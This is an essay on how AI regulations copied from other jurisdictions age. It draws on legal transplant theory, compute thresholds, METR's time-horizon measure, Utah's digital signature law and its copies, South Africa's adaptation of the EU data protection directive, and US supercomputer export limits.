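# When jurisdictions copy AI rules written for older systems

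## How rules age and how they are copied

A legal transplant is a rule that one legal system takes from another. Governments have borrowed law since antiquity. Much of continental Europe built its private law on Roman texts, and many former colonies kept the codes of the powers that had ruled them. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and legislators elsewhere have drawn on it, or on the rules of American states, to write their own AI rules. A follower jurisdiction is a country or state that bases its rule on one from elsewhere, and the source is the place it borrows from.

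Drafters write AI rules for the systems they know. By the time another country has copied those rules and put them into force, the systems on sale there may differ considerably from any the drafters had in mind. How much this matters depends on how long the copying took and, at least as much, on the kind of rule.

### Three delays

The age of a rule is the time between the day drafters fix its wording in the source text and the day it binds in the follower jurisdiction. This time has three parts. First, the source jurisdiction takes time to adopt the text after drafting it, because the text must go through committees, negotiations and votes. Then the follower takes time to adopt its own version, because its officials have to study the rule, fit it to local institutions and find parliamentary time. Finally, the duties apply some time after the follower adopts the rule, because legislators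 usually give companies a grace period and sometimes leave the details to a ministry.

Suppose drafters settle a definition ten months before their parliament passes it. A second country passes a copy eight months after the first passes, and the copy takes effect six months later. The definition is then 24 months old on its first day in force in the second country.

These delays can overlap. A follower that copies a bill starts its own work before the source has passed the act, so the rule is newer when it takes effect, but the follower may end up with wording that the source later drops. Rules also keep ageing once they are in force. If the follower made a static copy, fixed at one date, later amendments in the source do not change the follower's law. A dynamic reference, which points to the foreign text as amended from time to time, carries the amendments across, but it also lets a foreign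 legislature change domestic law.

### Why law trails technology

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic account of late regulation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, whole industries depend on it, and controlling it is slow and expensive. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the problem to a lack of early evidence, because a technology's effects show up only as companies build it into products, deploy it and scale it up.

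Unlike Collingridge's dilemma, which is about knowledge, the "pacing problem" is about speed. The phrase is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert. In it, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that legislators write statutes as if technology stood still, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react. His textbook case is a 1990 air pollution statute in which the US Congress set a scale of duties for states based on how far they exceeded the existing ozone limit. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit periodically. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the scale stopped making sense, and years of litigation followed.

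In that case, Congress tied a rule to a number without providing for the number's replacement. This was an avoidable drafting mistake, not a failure to foresee an invention. Most of the remedies that Marchant and colleagues collect are similarly practical: sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it; compulsory periodic reviews; and broad principles in place of detailed prescriptions.

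Dickinson (2026) argues that the problem starts with the legislation itself. He says new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, which entrenches established firms and replaces durable legal principles with "bespoke but brittle rules". He would rely instead on the general tools of the common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case. If he is right, a borrowed AI statute was a poor idea from the start, and delay only makes it worse. His argument is less useful to a follower whose courts do not make law in that way. His approach also leaves the rule unsettled until someone is harmed and a lawsuit is decided, which is slow too.

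### How an old rule misses its target

Age alone does not make a rule work badly. As the Australian legal scholar Bennett Moses (2007) points out in *Recurring Dilemmas*, traffic laws written before electric car windows existed still apply well to cars that have them. She is wary of describing law and technology as runners in a race, and instead distinguishes four problems. A new technology may call for a new law. It may make it unclear how an existing law applies. It may make an existing rule over-inclusive, covering things it was not meant for, or under-inclusive, missing things it was meant to cover. Or it may make the rule obsolete.

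Her illustration is a stock example among lawyers, a ban on vehicles in a park, which the authorities adopt to keep the place quiet and clean. If someone then invented a silent, clean "bubble car" that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, the unchanged rule would ban it for no good reason. The same rule might well not cover a noisy, dirty "hover car" that flies over the park without driving through it.

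Drafters often accept a poor fit on purpose, because a crude rule is easier to follow and enforce than a precise one. Bennett Moses argues that technological change upsets the balance they struck between precision and ease of use. A jurisdiction that copies the rule also copies a compromise that other drafters reached about older systems.

A rule can become obsolete because the conduct it governs changes or because the reason for it disappears. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to compensate copyright owners for copying onto digital tape. People then began copying over the internet, and the act, though still in force, did little for the owners. The reason disappeared for an 1872 California provision, which conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. The presumption was defensible while nobody could test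 paternity, but litigants were using blood tests as evidence from the 1930s, and in 1980 California began allowing them as evidence against the presumption.

### Rules on uses and rules on models

Some AI rules regulate particular uses of AI, while others regulate models regardless of how they are used. The EU uses "high-risk" for AI that is regulated because of its use, such as hiring staff or deciding on credit. Korea's and Canada's counterpart is "high-impact" AI. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The EU Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models.

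Rules on how AI is used tend to stay relevant longer. A duty to check hiring software for discrimination made sense for the simple scoring programs of ten years ago, and it still makes sense for a chatbot that reads applications. But the list of uses goes out of date, and so does the assumption that each system has only one use. A manager may ask a general assistant to rank candidates even though its developer never sold it for that purpose. It is then unclear who has the duty to check for discrimination.

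Rules on models need some way of picking out the models that matter, and legislators have often chosen training computation. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind a computer performs on numbers with a decimal point. A compute threshold is a legal limit stated as an amount of these, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Engineers estimate the total for a typical language model with a simple formula:

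training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 10 trillion tokens of training text (10^13) takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below a 10^25 threshold. Training it on twice as much text raises the figure to about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

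A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, without testing the model. But compute is only a proxy for what legislators care about, which is what the model can do. A threshold can therefore become under-inclusive and over-inclusive at the same time. It may miss models with dangerous abilities as developers find more efficient methods, and it starts to cover fairly ordinary models as chips get cheaper.

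### What happens to a rule when it travels

Comparative lawyers have long disagreed about whether a rule can move between countries. Alan Watson, a Scottish legal historian, argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that borrowing had been the main source of legal change in the Western world, and that rules move easily even between societies with little in common. Pierre Legrand replied in a 1997 article, *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"*, that a rule includes the meaning that the judges, officials and citizens of a particular place give its words. In his view, a country that copies the wording ends up with a different rule, because the original meaning does not carry over.

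If Watson is right, a follower imports the source's outdated assumptions along with its text. On Legrand's view, local courts and agencies interpret the words afresh, and may do so in light of newer technology. Both seem partly right about AI law, depending on the clause. A Korean or Brazilian judge has very little to interpret in a limit of 10^25 FLOP, but a great deal in a duty of "appropriate human oversight". Two countries that word that duty identically could therefore require quite different things of companies.

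Foreign rules can also take effect without local legislation. In 2012, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to set standards beyond its borders. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules worldwide because making one strict version of a product costs less than making several. Bradford expects this where the market is too big to abandon, the regulator is competent and strict, the people it protects cannot easily move elsewhere, and the product is hard to vary by market. In the de jure form, legislatures outside the EU enact similar rules. The de facto form can lead to the de jure form, because a company that already complies abroad has a reason to lobby for the same law at home, where it would bind local competitors.

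Only the de jure form produces an old rule in the sense relevant here. When companies comply worldwide by choice, people outside the EU get the rule when Europeans do and usually get the amendments too. A legislature that copies the text introduces the second and third delays. It is uncertain how far companies will extend EU rules on AI worldwide. A developer can switch off a feature for users in one region fairly cheaply, but it would have to train a separate model to confine a training duty to Europe.

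### How much changes in two years

Comparing a rule's age with a measure of AI progress gives a sense of how much AI has changed since the rule was written. The best-known measure is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

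In March 2025 the figure for the best models was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and reported that it doubles about every 3.6 months. The growth that a rule has missed is then:

growth = 2^(age of the rule ÷ doubling time)

At one doubling every 3.6 months, a text 24 months old predates about 6.7 doublings, or roughly a hundredfold increase. The longer-run trend was slower, with one doubling every six to seven months, according to a January note on the limits of the measure (METR, 2026). At seven months per doubling, the same text predates about 3.4 doublings, or an elevenfold increase.

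| Age of the rule | Growth at a 3.6-month doubling | Growth at a 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3 times |
| 24 months | 102 times | 11 times |
| 36 months | 1,024 times | 35 times |

Because growth compounds, the growth during each delay multiplies the growth during the others. In the earlier example of ten, eight and six months, dropping the six-month grace period would cut the growth missed from about 102-fold to 32-fold, though companies do need some of that time to prepare.

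The hundredfold figure is uncertain. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises growth over two years from about 104 times to about 295. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. That is reassuring, but a 10% change either way in a 3.6-month doubling time still gives anything from 67 to 170 times over two years. Equal multiples also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

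The measure also leaves out most of what laws regulate. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR noted in January that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A 50% success rate is also far too low for work where errors have serious consequences. The November update added tasks that call for judgment, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

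So a rule need not age at anything like the rate in the table. A hundredfold increase in the length of the software tasks a model can finish does not change the case for telling loan applicants why a bank refused them. Rules probably age in jumps, when a system becomes able to do something the drafters had assumed it could not. A duty to have a person review each output is workable while a system produces a few answers an hour, but not once thousands of copies of it act on their own. The time horizon gives some idea of how soon such jumps may come, but not of which rules they will affect.

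### The case for copying late

Delay can be useful to a jurisdiction that follows another. Collingridge's regulator has to choose between acting in ignorance and acting too late. A follower is in a better position because it can watch both the technology and another jurisdiction's law at work before it commits itself. The essay *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's dilemma is not a real dilemma, and that seems at least half true for followers. They can leave out definitions that confused companies and duties that regulators never managed to enforce.

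Copying another jurisdiction's AI rules can reduce the cost of compliance, because a company that has already written its technical documentation for the first jurisdiction can reuse most of it in a second with the same requirements. But companies must pay lawyers and engineers to deal with every improvement the second jurisdiction makes to the wording, so a jurisdiction that wants cheap compliance has a reason to keep even the clauses it thinks are bad.

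The third advantage is that a follower can use technology-neutral wording, which states the result a rule requires and leaves the means open. Bennett Moses illustrates the value and limits of this approach with car brakes. A law that requires one particular braking system excludes all others, so a better law requires cars to stop within a certain distance. That works for all the brakes drafters know about, but it would still put a future car at a disadvantage if it stopped slowly and avoided collisions in some other way. A rule general enough to cover every possible car ("all must act so as to preserve human life") would give manufacturers no guidance. A follower that redrafts in neutral terms therefore gets a newer rule that fits the technology of its own day but will also age as technology changes.

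All of this assumes that the source jurisdiction has some experience with its rules. Companies reveal which duties are unworkable only after the duties apply, which can be years after the source adopts them. A jurisdiction that copies the rules during those years can learn from little more than the text and other people's predictions about it.

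## Digital signature and data protection laws

By April 1996, thirteen months after Utah passed the first digital signature law in the United States, legislators in five other states had introduced bills modelled on it. It was too early to tell whether the law worked. Utah's law tied the legal effect of a signature to one technology. The European Union's 1995 data protection directive consists mostly of general principles, and far more countries copied it. Both sets of copies are now decades old, so we can compare how they aged.

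### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is calculated from the text being signed and a private key, a long number that the signer keeps secret. The signer publishes a matching public key. *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle 1996) describes the steps. To sign a contract, Alice's software reduces the text to a short code, called the digest, and encrypts it with her private key. She sends the encrypted digest to Bob with the contract. Bob's software computes the contract's digest, decrypts Alice's version with her public key and compares the two. If they match, whoever holds Alice's private key signed exactly that text, because changing even a comma would change the digest.

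This does not prove that the keys belong to Alice, since a forger could publish a public key under her name. To address this, a certification authority checks Alice's identity documents, then issues and digitally signs a certificate linking her name to her public key.

### Utah's act and its copies

Utah's governor signed the Digital Signature Act on 9 March 1995. A state agency licensed certification authorities, which had to undergo yearly audits and post a bond or letter of credit. An authority could operate without a licence, but only a licensed one could give its customers the act's main benefits: courts would presume that a signature with a valid certificate came from the person named in the certificate, and the document would count as written and signed. At first only Utah lawyers, financial institutions, title companies and some public bodies could get a licence. The legislature dropped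 that restriction in 1996, when it rewrote much of the act.

Biddle objected mainly to how the act divided losses. A customer who was careless with a private key faced potentially unlimited liability for what a thief signed with it, while a licensed authority could cap its own liability. He also questioned endorsing one technology when businesses were already trying others.

Other states copied Utah's digital signature act partly because no other model was available. An American Bar Association committee had planned to publish a model law in June 1995 but postponed it indefinitely. One member told Biddle that most of the committee thought legislation like Utah's was unnecessary. Biddle also noticed that Hawaii's proposed statute followed Utah's original 1995 text, which Utah rewrote in 1996. Washington's bill, he noted, kept a phrase from a Utah committee draft that Utah's legislators changed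 at the last minute.

Malaysia also copied Utah's act. Its *Digital Signature Act 1997* received royal assent on 18 June 1997 and, according to UTM, a Malaysian university, came into force on 1 October 1998, about three and a half years after Utah's governor signed the original. Its definitions resemble those in related American laws. Both the Malaysian act and the *Minnesota Electronic Authentication Act*, also from 1997, define accepting a certificate as approving it "while knowing or having notice of its contents". In the lower house, the opposition politician Lim Kit Siang complained that Utah had at least consulted the bar association, whereas Malaysia's attorney-general had consulted nobody, and warned that the bill would give Malaysians the same liability problems. The drafters made one large change to Utah's model by requiring certification authorities to hold licences.

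Malaysia had an alternative by then in the Model Law on Electronic Commerce, adopted in 1996 by UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws. Article 7 accepts any method of signing that identifies the signer and indicates approval, provided the method is as reliable as the purpose requires. In 2001, UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Electronic Signatures, which includes an article on treating signature technologies equally.

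The United States made the same change. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law for the states, and Congress used much of the same language in the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (Udell, 2000, *Digital Signature Laws*). Under UETA, an electronic signature can be any electronic sound, symbol or process that people attach to a record intending to sign it. Windley (2003) reported in *UETA and Digital Signatures* that 41 states had adopted the model by December 2002. Utah adopted it for records and signatures made from 1 May 2000, which let residents sign a contract by clicking "agree", without keys, a certificate or a licensed authority.

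### What use the licensing schemes got

Utah's scheme got very little use. Phil Windley, who had been the state's chief information officer, wrote in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* in December 2005 that the law was "not being used". The governor signed its repeal on 10 March 2006, eleven years after the original. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* attributes the repeal to two factors. Utah's commitment to one technology was out of step with the technology-neutral laws of 2000, and public-key signatures had never caught on in the state. Repealing the act also meant changing other laws that referred to it. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20*, as introduced, amended twelve other sections of the code, including rules on notaries, company filings and controlled drugs.

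Washington kept its copy for another thirteen years. By 2019 the state had no licensed certification authorities and had seen no activity for three years, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report HB 1908* (2019). Both chambers passed the repeal with no votes against. Staff dated the act to 1998, but the history notes in *Chapter 19.34 RCW Dispositions* trace it to 1996. Minnesota's version was still in the state's code in 2024.

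Malaysia's scheme did better. The Sun's *MCMC urged to review Digital Signature Act 1997* reported that three licensed authorities were operating when the act was about 20 years old, though a deputy minister had asked the regulator to study whether the law was still relevant. The state had created some of the demand by having taxpayers use digital certificates to file their returns online.

Public-key cryptography remained useful throughout these years. Web browsers rely on it to check that a site is genuine, using certificates that follow X.509, a technical standard named in Utah's act. But the legislators wrongly expected ordinary people to get certificates of their own. Udell (2002) explained in *Utah's PKI experiment* that this did not happen because online shops did not want to put customers through another registration procedure, and could tolerate fraud because cardholders' losses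 were capped at $50. A state that had waited five years before copying Utah could have learned this from Utah's experience.

### The 1995 Directive and its copies

The EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in October 1995, seven months after Utah's act. It required organisations to collect personal data only for stated purposes, keep it accurate and secure, and let people see and correct their data. It also restricted transfers of personal data to countries without "adequate" protection, which gave other governments a commercial reason to pass similar laws.

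Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973, and 172 countries had one by March 2025, according to *172 countries with data privacy laws* (2025) by Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor. An average of 3.3 countries a year joined the list over the whole period, and 5.4 a year since 2020. *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, by Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, gives a lower figure, probably in part because it counts comprehensive laws already in effect, while Greenleaf counts enacted laws. Neither total shows how many countries copied their laws, but in a 2012 article Greenleaf compared laws outside Europe with ten distinctive features of the European model and found that the average law had about seven.

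Countries have also kept revising these laws. Albania replaced its 2008 law with one in line with the EU's newer General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the new law took effect in February 2025, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf concluded for the first time that such revisions now matter more than new laws in countries that had none. Countries that have revised their laws may soon have to do so again, because the European Commission has proposed significant reforms to the GDPR, according to the IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*.

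### South Africa's 26-year-old rules

The South African Law Reform Commission used the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive as its main model when it drafted what became the Protection of Personal Information Act. Parliament received the bill in 2009. In January 2012 the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with the GDPR, but South Africa continued with its bill, and its president signed the act on 19 November 2013. The GDPR replaced the Directive on 25 May 2018. The main duties in the South African act came into force only on 1 July 2020, and organisations had another year to comply. By that deadline, the Directive's wording was nearly 26 years old and had not been law in the EU for three years.

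The act's main duties came into force more than six and a half years after the president signed it. The act needed a regulator, whose first members took office only in December 2016.

The general duties still worked as technology changed. Section 19 requires "appropriate, reasonable technical and organisational measures" to protect personal information, much as the Directive did. In July 2023 South Africa's Information Regulator fined the Department of Justice 5 million rand. The department had let its antivirus and intrusion-detection licences lapse, suffered a ransomware attack in 2021, and then failed to comply with the regulator's order to fix the problems. The duty easily covered this case, although its European drafters almost certainly didn't have ransomware in mind.

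The Directive's rule on foreign companies became outdated as websites spread. It applied to a company based outside the EU if the company used "equipment" in a member state, which made sense when processing people's data in a country usually meant having a computer there. European regulators later stretched the word to include a website visitor's own computer, on the ground that the site stored cookies on it. The GDPR replaced this test and applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. South Africa's act still applies to a foreign company if it uses "means" in the country.

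The rule on automated decisions is somewhere in between. The Directive gave people a right not to be subject to serious decisions based solely on automated processing, if the processing was meant to evaluate things like their creditworthiness or performance at work. This wording still fits software that screens job applicants, however advanced it is. But South Africa copied the limitation along with the right, so its section 71 covers only processing meant to produce a profile of the person. The GDPR has no such condition. Under all three texts, a company can argue that the rule does not apply because an employee took part in the decision.

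South Africa's drafters added to the rules they copied from the Directive by requiring organisations to notify people of security breaches and by protecting information about companies as well as individuals.

### The transplant effect

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, tried to measure how much this kind of adaptation matters. They studied 49 countries and classified ten as "origins" that had developed their legal systems mainly at home. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They counted a receiving country as "receptive" if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles, as British settlers in Australia did. Eleven of the 39 met that test.

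To measure how well each country's legal institutions worked, they combined five ratings from surveys covering 1980 to 1995, including the efficiency of the courts and the absence of corruption, into an index of "legality". They then ran a regression to see which features of a country predicted its score, removing those that made no significant difference. What remained was:

legality = constant − 3.017 × unreceptive − 2.060 × French law + 4.271 × OECD member

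Each term counts as 1 if the description fits the country and 0 if it does not. Other things being equal, unreceptive countries scored 0.7 standard deviations lower, and countries with French law scored 0.48 lower. Receptive countries scored about as well as origin countries. The equation accounts for 74% of the variation in scores.

The link with income was indirect. Unreceptive countries had weaker legal institutions, and countries with weaker institutions were poorer. Berkowitz and colleagues calculated that receptive borrowing would have raised Colombia's 1994 income per head from $1,400 to about $3,785. That figure deserves little weight because it is based on using a correlation across 49 countries to predict the outcome for one of them.

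Reclassifying doubtful cases such as Mexico and the United States did not overturn the main result, and neither did using different ratings from 1997–98. But only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, against 18 of the other 21, which left few countries for separating the two effects. Settlers also brought money, schooling and political power as well as familiarity with English law. The study is about entire legal systems, so it can only suggest what happens to a single statute.

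One of its examples resembles the problem of outdated rules. Colombia copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly, but left out a requirement that the state approve new corporations, which was then common in Europe. Near the end of the century, after most other countries had relaxed this requirement, Colombia revised its code on Chile's model and added it. The legislative records contain no explanation for either change.

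Berkowitz and colleagues advise borrowing from a country with a similar legal heritage, or else spending heavily on legal information and training before adopting the law. They also stress that people at home must want to use it. The digital signature laws suggest that this demand can matter more than heritage. Washington's copy of Utah's law fell out of use even though the two states have almost the same legal tradition. Malaysia, on the other side of the world, had some demand for certificates, and its licensed authorities stayed in business.

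### Who keeps a neutral rule up to date

General wording fared better over these decades than Utah's detailed scheme. The usual objection is that general wording leaves regulators and courts to do the work of updating the rule. Udell wrote in 2000 that nobody yet knew what the new signature laws would mean in practice, and Windley was uneasy that a click now had the same effect as a signature people had practised for years.

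Farley Anderson, who wanted to run for governor of Utah in 2010, collected supporters' signatures online, and state officials refused to count them. The Utah Supreme Court ruled in his favour in *Anderson v. Bell*, but the neutral definition of a signature in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) had left him to find out in the middle of a campaign whether his signatures were valid. Legislators then began work on narrower rules. Anderson's lawyer told Etopia News (2011) that one of their bills would overturn "thousands of years" of practice, in which any mark counts as a signature if the person means it as one. A section of the Utah Statutes (2024) now overrides UETA and bars electronic signatures on petitions for candidates, new parties and ballot measures, with some exceptions. *Digital Democracy* (Statford, 2013) urged the legislature to reconsider.

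Courts can also take many years to reach a question. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that putting personal data on a web page did not count as transferring it to every country where someone could read it, partly because the Directive's drafters could not have had that kind of web in mind. In December 2023 the same court ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender relies heavily. The right at issue dated from 1995, so companies had gone 28 years without a clear answer.

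When a European court or regulator reinterprets the Directive's words, the new interpretation does not automatically apply in a country that copied them. South African judges may find the 2023 ruling persuasive, but it does not bind them. A neutral rule therefore stays current only if the copying country has courts and a regulator able to reinterpret it, and Berkowitz and colleagues found those institutions to be weak in unreceptive countries. A country without such institutions may be better off with a precise rule that officials can apply easily, even though it will need replacing sooner.

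A jurisdiction can have both a general rule and detailed technical conditions. UNCITRAL's 2001 model law accepts any signature that is reliable enough for its purpose, and also lists technical conditions under which a signature counts as reliable. People who want certainty can meet the conditions, and everyone else can rely on the general rule. *Legal recognition of electronic and digital signatures in Malaysia*, by the law firm Rödl & Partner, describes a similar arrangement in Malaysia, which passed its neutrally worded Electronic Commerce Act in 2006 and kept its 1997 act alongside it. Utah also had a similar arrangement between 2000 and 2006, so it could repeal its detailed act without invalidating the way most people were already signing.

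## Export limits on powerful computers

The United States set precise limits for computer exports and had to keep replacing them, raising the main one seven times between 1994 and January 2002. Each limit was a figure for a computer's speed, so we can compare how quickly the limits rose with how quickly computers got faster.

### Why governments limited speed

Western governments began restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc in 1949, through a committee in Paris known as CoCom. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), the controls were fairly simple at first because only a few supercomputers existed and American firms made almost all of them.

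The main worry was nuclear weapons. A country that has data from real tests can simulate explosions on a fast computer, so it can test less often and hide its progress. But fast computers were never strictly necessary for designing weapons. The designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, and the F-22 fighter's designers used a supercomputer with about a quarter of the power of the mass-produced chips of 2001. An export limit could slow weapons development and make it more expensive, but could not prevent it.

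The Commerce Department, which issues the licences, measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A manufacturer could calculate this without running the machine, by working out how many calculations each processor could complete in a second, adjusting for the length of the numbers involved, and combining the results for all the processors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that a higher figure indicated more raw speed in principle, but not how a particular machine would perform on a particular program (GAO 1998).

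In 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, and buyers in Iran or North Korea could get almost nothing. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The table shows the speed above which an export needed a licence. From 1996 on, the limits shown are for civilian buyers in tier 3. Military buyers there had a lower limit until August 2000.

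| Announced or adopted | Limit | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2 times |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | new unit |

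### The limit against the machines

Between 1992 and January 2002 the limit rose 974-fold, which is 9.93 doublings:

doubling time = period ÷ log2(growth) = 120 months ÷ 9.93 ≈ 12 months

Computers improved more slowly than that. Intel's 386 processor, released in 1985, rated about 6 MTOPS, and most new desktop computers in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000, a doubling every 21 to 23 months. The fastest supercomputers improved faster than desktops, with their theoretical peak rising from 131 billion operations a second in June 1993 to 92 trillion in January 2005, a doubling about every 15 months.

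Part of the difference is due to the limit catching up with computers. By 1993, the 195 MTOPS limit was already so low that leaders of both parties in Congress wanted it changed. Starting from 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, the limit doubled every 13 or 14 months on average, which is close to the rate for supercomputers.

Officials also changed the kind of computer they based the limit on. In August 2000 they set the limit just above the 26,000 MTOPS of an eight-processor computer they expected to be widely available early the next year. In January 2002 they set it to match a server with four times as many processors (32), each about 1.8 times as fast.

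The limit also rose unevenly around this average. For civilian buyers, it stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years and then rose 27-fold in the next two and a half.

Some limits in less prominent parts of the regulations hardly changed. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), one anti-terrorism control still applied from 6 MTOPS, the speed of the 386. A clause on reviewing licence applications still used a 1990s figure of 500 MTOPS because officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it when they raised the main limit. A jurisdiction that copies a long regulation may copy forgotten numbers too, and its officials are less likely to know which ones the source jurisdiction no longer takes seriously.

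### Waiting periods

Congress slowed the process in a defence act for fiscal year 1998. Reports of American supercomputers at Russian and Chinese military research sites had alarmed Congress, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy Department objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence.

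The president could raise this notification level only by sending Congress a report and then waiting 180 days. The licence limit could rise immediately, so during the wait exporters had to give notice of sales that no longer needed a licence.

In July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review its limits every six months (Bureau of Export Administration, 2001). The 180-day wait before a new notification level took effect was about as long, so each level took effect just as the next was due. A level of 12,500 MTOPS took effect on 14 August 2000, and 16 days later the president sent Congress a report raising it to 28,000. The new level took effect on 26 February 2001 (Federal Register, 2000).

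By then Congress had cut the wait to 60 days, and the president had already reported a further increase to 85,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* gives 20 March 2001 as that increase's effective date, so the 28,000 level had applied for 22 days.

### How officials justified the increases

The act required each of the president's reports to address whether foreign suppliers already sold computers of the proposed speed, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO reviewed the reports and found all of them inadequate.

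GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the August 2000 report discussed only 22 of 172 known military uses for computers up to the new limit, and did not explain how any of the 22 would affect national security.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS rested on a forecast by industry representatives, who told officials that 32-processor servers would flood the market in early 2002. An industry coalition had also written to the government asking for a higher limit. GAO contacted the ten companies that the president's report named as makers of these servers and found that only Unisys was producing one (*Export Controls*, 2002). Some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no software or customers for such a powerful machine.

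The 2006 limit had a similar weakness. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had collected a lot of data but could not document how they used it to arrive at the limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops. Under that limit, 28 of the 29 computers that had needed licences since 2002 would no longer need one.

The Defense Department replied that computers had too many military uses, and computing changed too quickly, for anyone to analyse every use. It also pointed out that computers last only three to six years, so many of the 29 were becoming obsolete anyway. This is a reasonable complaint about the act, but the department never asked Congress to change the requirement.

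Defense Department officials told GAO in 2002 that they chose 190,000 MTOPS because of the market and what the administration thought it could control. Computers at or below that speed met 98% of the department's military computing needs. By then the limit mostly reflected what companies could sell and gave little indication of which computers were dangerous.

### Why clusters defeated the measure

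A cluster is a group of ordinary computers networked to work on one problem. GAO reported in 2000 that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. One of its photographs showed a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

The rule applied to each machine separately, so it could not stop a buyer from importing several computers below the limit and connecting them after delivery. The fastest mass-market chip expected in autumn 2000 had a rating of 6,100 MTOPS. Twelve computers with one such chip each would all be far below the limit, but their combined rating would be 73,200 MTOPS. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

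A cluster loses time passing data between machines, and experts told GAO that running one was harder than building one. A Defense Department study concluded in October 2001 that clusters did not match large single computers. The State Department replied that clusters could do the same work in the vast majority of cases. In 2000, GAO had called the control system ineffective because of clusters. It still objected to the 2002 increase, since a country that could buy a fast machine would avoid the difficulty of running a cluster.

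The State Department proved closer to the truth. By November 2005, 360 of the 500 fastest computers in the world were clusters, according to the Commerce Department's reply to GAO.

MTOPS was also flawed because it depended mostly on a chip's clock rate and left out the time taken to fetch data from memory. It also counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap home computers had become good at because they used it for sound and video. Counting this arithmetic could overstate these computers' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two.

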